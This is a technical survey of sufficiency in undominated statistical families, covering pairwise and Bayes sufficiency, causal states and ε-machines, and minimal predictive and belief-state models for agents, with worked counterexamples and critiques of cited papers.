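In a dominated family, any σ-algebra that contains a sufficient one is also sufficient, since it still determines the density ratios. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* states this for families in general, but Burkholder found in 1961 that without domination, a σ-algebra that contains a sufficient one may not be sufficient.

For example, suppose that for each positive x there is one hypothesis, under which the data are x or −x with equal probability. The absolute value is sufficient, because the sign is a fair coin flip under every hypothesis. A statistic that gives the absolute value, and also the sign when the data lie outside the set E, contains strictly more information. But given this statistic, the conditional probability that the data are positive is 1/2 in E and 0 or 1 elsewhere. No Borel function has these values,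 so the more informative statistic is not sufficient.

When no single measure covers all the hypotheses, a σ-algebra that contains a sufficient one may not be sufficient itself. Michaletzky (1987), in *On the σ-Fields Which are Larger than a Sufficient One*, calls this "one of the most peculiar features" of sufficient σ-algebras. He gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every σ-algebra larger than a given sufficient one to be sufficient too.

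Burkholder also showed that two sufficient σ-algebras can fail to be sufficient when combined, and he returned to the ordering of sufficient σ-algebras in 1962. Two sufficient statistics can fail in the same way. Suppose the data are a positive number x and two coin flips. Each hypothesis fixes x and makes the flips fair and independent. The events are Borel conditions on x, the condition that the flips match, combinations of these, and any set obtained by changing one of these events at countably many outcomes. "The first flip was heads" is not an event, because it would require changes at uncountably many outcomes.

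One observer records x and, if x is in E, the first flip. Another records x and, if x is in E, the second flip. Each record is sufficient, because the probability of a match is still 1/2 after seeing a single flip. If the observers pool their records, they know whether the flips matched when x is in E, but not otherwise. The conditional probability of a match is then 0 or 1 for x in E and 1/2 for other x. If a measurable function had these values, "x is in E" would be an event, which it is not. So the pooled records are not sufficient.

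### More hypotheses and more data

Null sets are why a family can have a smallest σ-algebra but no smallest statistic. When we compare σ-algebras, we can ignore a different null set for each event. But for one statistic to be a function of another outside a null set, the same null set has to work for every event. If countably many events generate the σ-algebra, the union of their null sets is still null, so the two comparisons agree. Rogge studied this relationship in *The relations between minimal sufficient statistics and minimal sufficient σ-fields* (1972).

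Suppose an agent adds hypotheses in a sequence of rounds, never dropping any, and a minimal sufficient σ-algebra exists after each round. Landers (1972) proved in *Sufficient and minimal sufficient σ-fields* that one then exists for all the hypotheses together. It consists of the questions that can be answered from the σ-algebras of the later rounds combined, however many early rounds we leave out.

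The result depends on minimality. *A Heredity Property of Sufficiency* (Hille, 1997) describes an example by Landers in which the σ-algebra after each round is sufficient but not necessarily minimal, and the σ-algebra constructed from these rounds is not sufficient. Hille proved that the constructed σ-algebra always contains a sufficient one, so this is another case in which adding information to a sufficient summary makes it insufficient. Landers also showed that this can't happen if countably many events generate all the events in the model.

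Repeating an experiment can also create or destroy a minimal summary. Mattner (2001) reports in *Minimal sufficiency of order statistics in convex models* that Landers gave examples of undominated families that have a minimal sufficient σ-algebra for one observation but not for two independent observations from the same distribution, and of others for which the reverse is true. An agent can therefore have a minimal summary of one reading but none of two readings together.

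The situation is better when separate experiments have separate unknowns. In *Minimal Sufficient Statistics for Families of Product Measures*, Landers (1974) considered countably many independent experiments, each with its own family of hypotheses. He proved that the combined family has a minimal sufficient statistic exactly when every component has one, and that the combined statistic is the list of the components' statistics. The theorem requires that countably many events generate the events in each experiment and that the distributions be "perfect", a regularity condition that holds for all Borel distributions on the real line. Landers gives examples showing that these assumptions are needed.

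### Undominated families that do have a minimal summary

Domination guarantees that a minimal sufficient σ-algebra exists, but one can exist without it. For example, no single measure dominates the distributions of infinite sequences of coin flips with unknown bias, yet the limiting fraction of heads, L, is minimal sufficient.

L is sufficient. Under bias θ, L equals θ with probability 1, so learning L doesn't change the distribution of the sequence. The same rule therefore works for every hypothesis: given L = ℓ, the sequence has the distribution of flips of a coin with bias ℓ.

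To show that L is minimal, let S be any sufficient σ-algebra, and consider the question "Is L in B?", where B is a Borel set. Let k be the conditional probability of a yes given S, which is the same function for every hypothesis because S is sufficient. Under hypothesis θ, the answer is certain to be yes if θ is in B and no otherwise, so k equals 1 or 0 accordingly, with probability 1. The event k = 1 belongs to S, and it agrees with the event that L is in B except on a null set. S therefore contains every question about L, up to null sets.

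The same result follows from the theorem in *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* that a complete sufficient statistic is minimal for any family, dominated or not. A statistic T is complete if any function of T that averages zero under every hypothesis is zero outside a null set. L is complete because the average of f(L) under bias θ is f(θ), so if the average is zero for every θ, f is zero everywhere.

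The ball with unknown speed also has a minimal summary, which is the complete measurement. The observer can't merge any distances because each is certain under some hypothesis. Hasegawa and Perlman discuss a similar family on the interval from 0 to 1, which contains every distribution with a density and every distribution concentrated at a single point. The point distributions alone force a sufficient σ-algebra to contain every Borel set. Sufficiency gives each Borel set a conditional probability that is the same under every hypothesis. If the data are certain to be x, this probability must equal 1 at x when x is in the set and 0 when it is not. The set is therefore where the conditional probability equals 1, so the σ-algebra contains it.

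Hasegawa and Perlman proved that a condition they call coherence, which is weaker than domination, also guarantees a minimal sufficient σ-algebra. This last family isn't coherent, so coherence isn't necessary either. A later paper, *Sufficiency in the non-weakly dominated case* (1992), gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a minimal sufficient σ-algebra to exist in families that don't satisfy weak domination, another broad generalization of domination.

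### Do the counterexamples survive on well-behaved spaces?

Pitcher's family may seem contrived, since the non-Borel set E is built into the list of hypotheses. Ramamoorthi (1982), in *Sufficiency and pairwise sufficiency in standard Borel spaces. II*, assumes conditions that exclude such lists. The data and the labels θ must both come from standard Borel spaces, such as the real line or any Borel subset of it, and the probability P_θ(A) must be a measurable function of θ for every event A. Pitcher's family violates the measurability condition, because the labels that give the positive numbers probability 1/2 are exactly the members of E.

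However, a modified family meets the requirement and still has no minimal sufficient σ-algebra. The modification uses analytic sets, which are projections of Borel sets. A Borel set F in the plane can have a projection onto the horizontal axis that is not Borel. Choose an F whose projection A is a non-Borel set of positive numbers, and consider these hypotheses:

- For every positive x, the data are x or −x, with probability 1/2 each.
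- For every point (x, t) in F, the data are certain to be x.

The labels are the positive numbers and the points of F, and the probability of each event is a measurable function of the label. The number t does not affect the data and is included only to make the set of labels Borel, even though A is not.

Let the data range over the nonzero numbers, and suppose that M is a minimal sufficient σ-algebra. If a positive x is not in A, only one hypothesis gives x or −x positive probability, so an observer can merge the two without losing sufficiency. M must therefore merge them too. Again let g be the conditional probability given M that the data are positive. For a positive x outside A, g(x) is 1/2, as before. For x in A, one hypothesis makes x certain, so g(x) is 1. A is therefore the set of positive numbers where g equals 1, which would make it Borel. But A is not Borel, so no minimal sufficient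 σ-algebra exists.

Burkholder's examples depend more on which summaries we allow. The family in which the sign is always a fair coin flip already meets the requirement, because E is used only to define the summary. But no Borel function T can keep the sign for data outside E and drop it for data inside E, because the set of x for which T(x) = T(−x) is Borel and E is not.

Suppose that the data come from a standard Borel space and that T is a real-valued Borel statistic whose σ-algebra contains a sufficient σ-algebra S. Then T is sufficient. Since S is sufficient, one conditional distribution of the data given S works for every hypothesis. We can condition this distribution further on T rounded to one decimal place, then two, and so on. The limit is a measurable function of T and gives the conditional distribution of the data given T under every hypothesis. The same argument applies to a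 pair of Borel statistics.

An agent limited to Borel statistics can never lose sufficiency by recording more, but it may still have no smallest sufficient summary. In the modified family, each statistic that merges a single pair is Borel, and the proof that no smallest sufficient summary exists uses only these statistics.

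## Is it enough to tell hypotheses apart two at a time?

An agent comparing two hypotheses needs only their likelihood ratio, which is the density of the data under one hypothesis divided by the density under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A summary of the data is pairwise sufficient if it determines the likelihood ratio for every pair of hypotheses, which means it is sufficient for each pair taken separately.

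Comparing hypotheses two at a time is attractive because the average of two distributions dominates both, so the trouble described in the previous section can't arise. But a single summary has to work for every pair. In the earlier example with four outcomes, an agent could merge a and b when comparing P₁ with P₂, but not when comparing either of them with P₃. A pairwise sufficient summary for the three hypotheses must therefore keep a and b separate.

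Every sufficient σ-algebra is pairwise sufficient, since a conditional distribution that works for all the hypotheses also works for any two of them. *Application of the Radon-Nikodym Theorem to the Theory of Sufficient Statistics* (Halmos and Savage, 1949) introduced pairwise sufficiency as a weaker notion that could partly make up for the failure of its results in undominated families. How much weaker it is depends on the family.

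### Why pairs are enough in a dominated family

Suppose the family is dominated and S is a pairwise sufficient σ-algebra. Let P* = Σ cₙP_θₙ be the mixture from the earlier construction, and let f_θ again be the density of P_θ with respect to P*. Fix a hypothesis θ, and let rₙ be the likelihood ratio of P_θₙ to P_θ. The density of a mixture is the weighted sum of its components' densities, so

1/f_θ = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + …

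(Where P_θ has density zero, the sum is infinite and f_θ is 0.) The answers in S determine every ratio on the right, so they determine f_θ for every θ. In a dominated family, a σ-algebra that determines all the f_θ is sufficient, so S is sufficient. *Sufficiency and Estimation* proves the result this way, with weights cₙ = 1/2ⁿ.

The proof uses domination only to get a countable list of hypotheses whose mixture has the same null sets as the whole family. Because the list is countable, the sum is measurable, and the exceptional null sets, one for each ratio, together still form a null set.

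An agent whose data are finite strings of symbols can therefore compare hypotheses in pairs without losing information, because its family of hypotheses is always dominated. If one hypothesis has the same null sets as the whole family, it can serve as P*, and the agent needs only the ratios to that hypothesis. With a hundred hypotheses, that means 99 ratios instead of 4,950.

The proof also applies to any countable part of an undominated family, so a pairwise sufficient summary is sufficient for every countable set of hypotheses. It can fail to be sufficient only for an uncountable set, so comparing hypotheses in larger finite groups would reveal no defect that comparing pairs had missed.

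### The square and its diagonal

Ramamoorthi gives an example of such a defect. The data are a point (u, v) in the unit square. For each θ between 0 and 1, one hypothesis is that the point is uniformly distributed on the vertical line u = θ. A further hypothesis is that it is uniformly distributed on the diagonal u = v.

Suppose the agent records only the horizontal coordinate u. To decide between two vertical lines, it checks which one matches u. To decide between the line at θ and the diagonal, it checks whether u equals θ, which has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. It can also replace the lost coordinate v by drawing it uniformly if u = θ and setting it equal to u otherwise. Therefore, u is pairwise sufficient.

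u is sufficient only if a single rule for replacing v works under every hypothesis. Let k(u) be the probability, given u, that the point is on the diagonal.

- If the line at θ is the true hypothesis, u is certain to be θ, and the point is on the diagonal with probability zero. So k(θ) = 0, and this holds for every θ.
- If the diagonal is the true hypothesis, the point is certain to be on it. So k(u) = 1 for almost every u.

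No function meets both demands. The replacement rule worked for each pair only because it was allowed to depend on θ.

Suppose the diagonal is the true hypothesis and the agent records u = 0.3. The diagonal beats every line except the one at 0.3, which beats the diagonal. For any pair of hypotheses chosen in advance, such a mistake has probability zero. But an agent that looks at u before choosing which hypotheses to compare will always find a line that beats the truth. It can't tell from u whether the point came from the diagonal or from one of the lines. Someone who sees both coordinates can tell, with probability 1, by checking whether they are equal.

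The remedy is to enlarge the σ-algebra of events that u determines. For each pair of hypotheses, we add every event that is null under both and take the σ-algebra generated by the result. We then keep only the events that belong to the enlarged σ-algebra for every pair.

The event "the point is on the diagonal" passes this test. It is null under any two vertical lines. For the vertical line at θ and the diagonal, it differs from the event "u is not θ" only on a set that is null under both. Up to null sets, the enlarged σ-algebra corresponds to recording u and whether the point is on the diagonal. This record is sufficient, because v equals u for points on the diagonal and is uniform for points off it.

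The enlarged summary isn't minimal. Only one hypothesis gives the diagonal positive probability, so the agent can merge all the points on the diagonal. The summary then records only which hypothesis is true, and this is the minimal sufficient statistic here.

Ramamoorthi proves that the same enlargement works for a class of undominated families. He starts with a countably generated, pairwise sufficient σ-algebra and assumes that the family is dominated by a measure assembled measurably from finite measures on disjoint Borel sets. In the square, these sets are the diagonal and each vertical line without its diagonal point.

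### Conditions for gluing the pairs together

The enlargement works when functions that agree on small groups of hypotheses can be glued into one function. Hasegawa and Perlman formalized this requirement. An assignment gives each hypothesis P a function f_P of the data, with values between 0 and 1. It is countably coherent if, for any countable list of hypotheses, some single function equals f_P with probability 1 under each P on the list. A family is coherent if, for every countably coherent assignment, some single function equals f_P with probability 1 under every P in the family. Countable coherence only needs to be checked on finite lists, because a limiting argument extends it to countable ones.

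Suppose S is pairwise sufficient, and let f_P be the conditional probability of an event given S under P. S is then sufficient for every countable list of hypotheses, so these functions are countably coherent. If the family is coherent, a single function f equals f_P almost surely under every hypothesis P. This f may depend on more than the answers in S, but for each pair of hypotheses it equals a function of those answers outside a set null under both. It therefore depends only on the enlarged σ-algebra, so that σ-algebra is sufficient. In the square, f for the event "the point is on the diagonal" is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so u alone doesn't determine it.

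Pitcher (1965) gave an earlier condition in *A More General Property than Domination for Sets of Probability Measures*. He called a family compact if certain bounded sets of functions are compact in a topology where two functions are close when their weighted averages are close under finitely many hypotheses. He showed that this is also equivalent to a gluing condition, that functions that agree on every finite list of hypotheses must have a common version. Every dominated family is compact. Ramamoorthi reports that compactness is now known to be equivalent to coherence, which Hasegawa and Perlman had described as slightly weaker.

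Pitcher constructed a σ-algebra for every compact family and claimed that it was minimal sufficient. He took the density of P with respect to P + Q for every pair P, Q in the family, generated a σ-algebra from these densities and enlarged it. The result is sufficient, but Hasegawa and Perlman showed that it can be far from minimal. Their counterexample has three hypotheses, under which the data are uniform on [0, 1], [1, 2] or [2, 3]. The minimal sufficient statistic is the interval that contains the data.

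The first two hypotheses both give [2, 3] probability zero, so when Pitcher's recipe compares them, the density on that interval can be anything. Hasegawa and Perlman chose a version that rises steadily across the interval, and made the corresponding choice for the other pairs. Together, these densities determine the exact position of the data point, so the recipe returns the whole Borel σ-algebra.

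The textbook likelihood-ratio test fails for a similar reason. Cavalcante and Patriota fixed it by using only countably many hypotheses, but that can't help here because there are already only three. The arbitrary values lie on a set that has probability 0 under both hypotheses in one pair but probability 1 under the third. An agent that builds its summary from pairwise ratios therefore has to ignore each ratio wherever both hypotheses in the pair rule out the data. The mixture P* avoids the problem because it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under any of the hypotheses.

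Hasegawa and Perlman saw no general way to choose the right versions, so they proved indirectly that a minimal sufficient σ-algebra exists. Let M be the intersection of all the sufficient σ-algebras, with the null sets included in each. Any countable list of hypotheses is dominated, and they used a martingale convergence theorem to show that M is sufficient for the list. The conditional probabilities of an event given M are therefore countably coherent, and coherence gives one function that serves every hypothesis. This function depends only on the answers in each sufficient σ-algebra, and so only on those in M. M is therefore sufficient, and so minimal.

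The proof doesn't show how to construct M, and Hasegawa and Perlman thought a constructive proof unlikely. But Ghosh, Morimoto and Yamada (1981), in *Neyman Factorization and Minimality of Pairwise Sufficient Subfields*, found a simpler proof that starts from a construction. The construction uses the support of each hypothesis P, an event that has probability 1 under P and contains no P-null event with positive probability under another hypothesis. They set the density for each pair to zero outside the supports of the two hypotheses. In the example with three intervals, this removes the rising pieces and leaves only the name of the interval.

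### Ordinary data spaces

Pitcher gives an example of a coherent family that no σ-finite measure dominates. The example combines uncountably many separate models, each on its own data space. A set is an event in the combination if its part in each space is an event there. If each model is compact, so is the combination, because functions on the separate spaces can be glued together with no condition linking them.

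The collection of events in this example is very large. Rogge (1972), in *Compactness and Domination*, proved that if countably many events generate the rest, every coherent family is dominated by a σ-finite measure. The Borel sets of the line, the plane and the space of infinite sequences of real numbers meet this condition. For an agent whose data are numbers, images or sensor readings, coherence and compactness therefore cover no families beyond the dominated ones.

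The square isn't coherent. Let E be a non-Borel set of numbers between 0 and 1, and assign the constant function 1 to the line at θ if θ is in E, and the constant 0 to every other hypothesis. For any countable list of hypotheses, a single Borel function agrees with these assignments, since countably many lines can be handled one by one. But if one Borel function f agreed with all of them, its average along the line at θ would be a Borel function of θ, equal to 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. That would make E Borel, so no such f exists.

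Ramamoorthi avoids Rogge's theorem with a weaker condition, "weak coherence," which requires gluing only when f_θ(x) is jointly measurable in θ and x. This excludes assignments based on E. The square satisfies weak coherence, which is sufficient for his enlargement theorem.

Another solution is to allow more events. Klein and Köstenberger (*Can the $L^1$-$L^\infty$ duality be restored…?*, 2026) construct a canonical extension of the events for families that split into pieces with disjoint supports, so that functions on the separate pieces can be glued together. Their examples include infinite sequences from any parametric model in which the data determine the parameter with probability 1, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias. "The long-run fraction of heads is in E" then becomes an event even if E is not Borel, and it has probability 0 or 1 under every hypothesis.

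Adding events creates a problem for agents that put a prior over the hypotheses. If E has no well-defined length, a uniform prior over the coin's bias leaves the new event's probability undefined. Liebrich, Maggis and Svindland (2020), in *Model Uncertainty*, study the same kind of gluing in mathematical finance, where it is called aggregation, and find that adding events makes it possible only under specific circumstances.

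### The smallest summary for comparing pairs

An agent that only compares hypotheses in pairs might settle for pairwise sufficiency and look for the smallest summary that achieves it. Fujii studies this problem for majorized families, in which every hypothesis has a density with respect to a common measure that need not be σ-finite. Every hypothesis in such a family has a support. The square is majorized. So is the family for the ball with unknown speed, where each hypothesis makes one distance certain and the common measure can be the one that counts points.

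Some families aren't majorized. Liebrich and colleagues observe that if the hypotheses include the uniform distribution on an interval and every point distribution on it, the uniform distribution has no support. Any proposed support contains points that have probability zero under the uniform distribution but probability one under another hypothesis.

A sufficient σ-algebra that can't be reduced further is automatically the smallest, but a pairwise sufficient one need not be. In the ball example, say an agent can ask whether the distance is on any countable list that leaves out 1 metre. It can tell 2 metres apart from both 1 and 3 by asking "Is it 2?", and it never needs to ask "Is it 1?" These questions generate a σ-algebra that is pairwise sufficient and, by Fujii's results, can't be reduced further.

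If there were only finitely many distances, the agent could identify 1 metre by ruling out the others. Here it would need uncountably many negative answers, and a σ-algebra allows only countably many to be combined.

A second agent could do the same but leave out 2 metres. A smallest pairwise sufficient σ-algebra would have to be contained in both agents' σ-algebras. An agent using it could ask only about lists that omit both distances, so it couldn't tell 1 metre from 2. Therefore no smallest pairwise sufficient σ-algebra exists, and two agents that have each reduced their summaries as far as possible may end up with different information. Ghosh and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many minimal pairwise sufficient σ-algebras when the hypotheses are discrete, every set is an event, and the data space is uncountable with no null points.

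Fujii's general result concerns atoms, which are regions of the data space that pairwise likelihood ratios can't divide further. Each distance is an atom for the ball, and each line is one for the square. He proves that an undominated majorized family always has a minimal pairwise sufficient σ-algebra, but no smallest one if there are two or more atoms. The case of a single atom reduces to that of none.

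Without atoms, the answer depends on which events the model contains. In one of Fujii's examples, each hypothesis is a normal distribution with mean zero on a vertical line in the plane, and the family includes every line and every variance. If every event involves only countably many lines, or all but countably many, a smallest pairwise sufficient σ-algebra exists. There is no smallest one if the model also contains the horizontal strips of points within a distance r of the horizontal axis, for every positive rational r. The agent can then record the distance from the axis without recording the line, so it can again leave one line out of its record and identify it only by contrast with the others.

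Requiring the summary to contain the support of every hypothesis is enough to restore a smallest σ-algebra. The agent must then be able to tell whether the data fall in each hypothesis's support, without reference to a rival. For the ball, this adds the missing question "Is it 1 metre?" For the square, it adds "Is the point on the diagonal?", which can't be determined from the horizontal coordinate alone. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a smallest σ-algebra of this kind exists whenever every hypothesis has a support, and they built it from the corrected density ratios.

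Even this summary may not be sufficient. For the ball, the summary consists of the countable sets of distances and their complements. An agent restricted to these events can confirm or reject any particular distance, but it can't tell whether the ball went less than half a metre. *Sufficiency and Estimation* uses the same σ-algebra to show that pairwise sufficiency doesn't imply sufficiency. Its example takes all distributions concentrated on countable sets of numbers between 0 and 1.

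The usual factorization test doesn't detect the loss. Yamada (1981) proved in *Neyman Factorization Theorems in the Case of Non-Equivalent Dominating Measures* that, for a broad class of dominating measures that need not be σ-finite, the densities factorize through a σ-algebra exactly when it is pairwise sufficient and contains the supports. For the ball, each hypothesis has a density with respect to the counting measure that is 1 at one distance and 0 elsewhere. This density depends only on whether the data equal that distance, so the restricted summary passes the test. In an undominated family, an agent can therefore use factorization to check that it has kept what it needs to compare any two hypotheses, but not that it has kept everything relevant to the whole family.

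## Does an agent with one predictive distribution always have a minimal state?

In the last three sections, one summary had to work for every hypothesis in a family, with no weights attached to the hypotheses. An agent with a prior has an easier problem because it averages its hypotheses into a single joint distribution of the past X, which it has observed, and the future Y, which it wants to predict. Such an agent always has a minimal summary of the past, the conditional distribution of Y given X, provided that X and Y take values in standard Borel spaces. These include the spaces of finite and infinite sequences of symbols or real numbers.

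### Why the conditional distribution is minimal

For each past x, let T(x) be the conditional distribution of Y given X = x. On standard Borel spaces, we can choose these distributions so that the probability of any event B under T(x) is a measurable function of x. T is then a statistic whose values are probability distributions.

A statistic S(X) is sufficient for predicting Y if the rest of the past adds nothing to it. This means that for every event B about the future,

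P(Y ∈ B | X) = P(Y ∈ B | S(X))

with probability 1. T is sufficient because the left-hand side is the probability that T(X) gives to B, so anyone who knows T(X) can compute it.

Now let S be any sufficient statistic. The right-hand side depends only on S(X), so S(X) determines the probability that T(X) assigns to B, outside a null set that may depend on B. A standard Borel space has a countable list of events whose probabilities determine the whole distribution. Because the list is countable, the union of the null sets for its events is also null. S(X) determines the probability that T(X) assigns to every listed event outside this union, and therefore determines T(X) itself. So T is a function of every sufficient statistic, up to null sets.

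The proof uses no dominating measure, because it involves only one distribution and a countable list of events. An undominated family can lack a minimal sufficient σ-algebra because each of its uncountably many hypotheses has its own null sets. If we let Y be the hypothesis instead of the future, T(x) is the posterior. Even a family with no minimal sufficient σ-algebra therefore has a minimal summary for each prior, provided that the hypotheses have labels in a standard Borel space and the probability of each event is a measurable function of the label.

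### The price of using a prior

The summary is canonical only up to sets that the agent's prior gives probability zero, and these sets can differ between priors. Recall the point (u, v) in the unit square, which comes from either a vertical line or the diagonal. Suppose one agent rules out the diagonal and spreads its prior evenly over the vertical lines. After seeing the point, it is certain the point came from the line at u, so its minimal summary is u. A second agent gives the diagonal a prior probability of 1/2, so its summary must also record whether u equals v. The first agent gives that event probability zero, so it expects to lose nothing by forgetting v. If the point did come from the diagonal, the first agent has discarded the evidence that the second would use to detect this.

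There are no such exceptions when the past is a finite string and the agent gives every finite string positive probability. A different prior can still lead to a different summary, as it did for the agent who thought the coin's bias could only be 0.2 or 0.8.

A statistic is Bayes sufficient for a family if it gives the same posterior as the full data under every prior. *A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic* (Blackwell and Ramamoorthi, 1982) shows that in a Borel setting every classically sufficient statistic is Bayes sufficient, but the converse is false. In its counterexample, a Bayesian can reduce the probability of error in a hypothesis test to zero by choosing a different test for each prior, but a classical statistician can't, because a classical test has to work under every hypothesis. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) cites this result with the implication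 reversed, but this doesn't affect its theorems, which only use sufficiency under a single distribution.

### Causal states

Let X be the entire past and Y the entire future of a process that produces one symbol after another. A causal state is a class of pasts that all give the same distribution over the future, so the causal states are the classes on which T is constant. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) developed the theory in *Computational Mechanics* for stationary processes (those whose probabilities don't change over time) with a countable set of symbols.

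The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, because two pasts that give the same distribution over futures still do after the same symbol is added to both. An agent can therefore update its state without revisiting old data. The ε-machine of a process consists of the function from pasts to causal states and the probability, given the current state, of emitting each symbol and moving to each next state.

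Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are optimal, minimal and unique. They measure the memory a set of states requires by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state.

Causal states are optimal because they predict as well as the whole past, and no function of the past can do better. The proof of minimality compares them with a rival set of states that is also a function of the past and predicts equally well. If one rival state mixed pasts from two causal states, its prediction would be an average of two different distributions. Such an average has more entropy than the distributions have on average, so the rival would predict worse. Each rival state must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from a null set. This makes the causal state a function of the rival state, so its entropy can't be greater than the rival's. If the two entropies are equal,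 the function is invertible and the rival states are a relabelling of the causal states, up to null sets.

Comparing entropies is informative only when they are finite. A process can have infinitely many causal states, even a continuum, and their entropy can be infinite. The proof for T covers these cases because it doesn't use entropy.

Loomis and Crutchfield (2021), in *Topology, Convergence, and Reconstruction of Predictive States*, show how to obtain the conditional distributions from finite pasts. With a finite alphabet, they condition on the last k symbols, and for almost every past the probabilities of all finite continuations converge as k grows. With real-valued observations, an exact past usually has probability zero, so they condition on each of the last n values lying within a small distance of the observed one. Convergence holds for almost every past if the observations lie in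 a closed, bounded region and the distance is the same for all n values and shrinks to zero as n grows.

Causal states are minimal for predicting the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that an agent that only has to predict a few symbols ahead may be able to merge some of them. For example, the repeating sequence 001001001… has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle. The next symbol is 0 at two of these positions, so an agent predicting only one symbol ahead can merge them. But after it sees a 0 from the merged state, it doesn't know whether the next symbol will be 0 or 1. If it has to compute its new state from its old state and the latest symbol, it needs all three causal states.

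### The golden mean process

The golden mean process is a random sequence of 0s and 1s that never contains two 0s in a row. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the last symbol affects the future, so there are two causal states:

- A: the last symbol was 1.
- B: the last symbol was 0.

The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so B is half as common as A. Their probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and the memory required is

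(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

An agent could remember the last two symbols instead and make the same predictions. The three possible pairs, 11, 10 and 01, are equally likely, so this memory takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Pasts that contain 00 have probability zero, so a minimal predictor can assign them to either state.

The memory is larger than the information the past carries about the future. Before looking at the past, the agent has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Once it knows the last symbol, it has one bit of uncertainty in state A and none in state B, or 0.667 bits on average. The past therefore carries about 0.252 bits of information about the future.

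This is also the total information that the infinite past shares with the infinite future. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2022) proves that two variables can be simultaneously replaced by their minimal sufficient statistics about each other without changing the information they share. In the golden mean process, the last symbol is the minimal summary of the past for predicting the future, and the next symbol is the minimal summary of the future for inferring the past. States A and B both allow the next symbol to be 1. The agent can't know in advance when the distinction between them will matter, so it has to store 0.918 bits to use 0.252.

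### Smaller models that are not functions of the past

*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) presents the ε-machine as an exact solution to the problem of "optimal minimal predictive modeling". The theorems compare it only with other predictive models, whose states are functions of the past. A generative model only has to produce sequences with the right probabilities, so the past need not determine its hidden states.

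Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it stays in its current state or switches, with equal probability. It outputs 0 when it switches from B to A, and 1 otherwise, so after a 0 it is always in A. If n 1s follow, the source either stayed in A throughout or moved to B at one of the n steps and stayed there. These n + 1 histories are equally likely, so the source is in B with probability n/(n + 1), and the next symbol is 0 with half that probability.

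| 1s since the last 0 | Probability that the source is in B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Long-run frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| n | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) | (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² |

Every row gives a different prediction, so the process has infinitely many causal states. An observer has to count the 1s since the last 0, which takes about 2.71 bits of memory on average. The source has two equally likely states, so it needs only one bit. The observer needs more because it has to infer the source's random transitions from the output.

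A minimal generative model may also not be unique. The golden mean process has a second two-state model, in which the hidden state is the next symbol. From state 1, the model outputs 1 and moves to either state with probability 1/2. From state 0, it outputs 0 and moves to state 1. This model produces the same sequences as the ε-machine, and its states also have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A one-state model couldn't produce these sequences, because its symbols would be independent. But the two models aren't relabellings of each other, because after a 1 the ε-machine is certainly in state A, while the other model could be in either of its states.

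Rosas and colleagues study generative models because they want efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents. One way to shrink such a model is bisimulation, which merges hidden states that behave alike. The result may not be the smallest possible model, and they know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest one.

Allowing negative "probabilities" gets around this problem. If the predictions from one hidden state are a weighted combination of the predictions from the others, linear algebra can remove that state, even if some of the weights are negative. Repeating this always leads to a model with the fewest possible states of this kind, and the model still gives every observable sequence its correct probability. But it can't run as a simulation, because a hidden state with a probability of −0.2 can't be sampled. Which model counts as minimal therefore depends on whether we require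 its states to be functions of the past, require only that they can be sampled, or require neither.

### Agents that act

An agent that acts needs to predict what would follow from each of its possible plans. Rosas and colleagues group histories of actions and observations into classes, where two histories belong together if they give the same distribution over future observations for every sequence of future actions. These classes are the states of the ε-transducer, the counterpart of the ε-machine for agents that act. The ε-transducer is the unique minimal predictive model, and merging equivalent states in any other predictive model produces it. Reinforcement learning researchers call a closely related construction a predictive state representation.

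The paper gives the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the bottom, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A model that tracks the order of the cards has 13! states, or about 6.2 billion. The paper suggests that the robot only needs the numbers of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. This works on the first pass through the deck but fails afterwards, because the cards then repeat in the same order. Red then black gives the same counts as black then red, yet the robot should expect a different colour when the first card returns to the top. The robot therefore has to remember the order of up to 13 colours, which still takes at most 16,383 states.

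The usual alternative to a predictive state is a belief state, which is the posterior distribution over a model's hidden states given the history. The agent updates this posterior by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Rosas and colleagues prove that belief states generate observations with the same probabilities as the original model. However, belief states are generally not minimal, since two different beliefs can lead to the same predictions.

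Belief states also depend on the choice of hidden states. An agent who has just seen a 1 gives each hidden state a probability of 1/2 under the next-symbol model of the golden mean process, but is certain of state A under the ε-machine. Both models make the same predictions, so they lead to the same predictive states.

### Does a minimality theorem for beliefs hold?

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, nevertheless prove that the posterior over hidden states is minimal. They use it to design a planner in which a language model sees only the posterior and never the raw history. Their theorem concerns internal representations that satisfy two axioms:

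- The agent can compute the new representation from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation.
- If two histories have the same representation, they give the same posterior over hidden states and, for every action, the same distribution over the next observation.

Every representation that satisfies the axioms determines the posterior, so the posterior is the coarsest of them. The proof is correct, and it is short because the second axiom already requires histories with different posteriors to have different representations.

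The result fails if we drop the requirement about hidden states and the agent only has to predict observations, because observations may not distinguish every hidden state. Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin and can also press a switch that turns a lamp on or off in a sealed room. The lamp starts off, and no observation ever depends on it. The agent is always certain whether the lamp is on, so its posterior has two possible values and there are two belief states. But the coin is fair in either case, so a representation with a single state predicts every observation equally well. That representation satisfies the first axiom and the part of the second that concerns observations, yet it doesn't determine the posterior.

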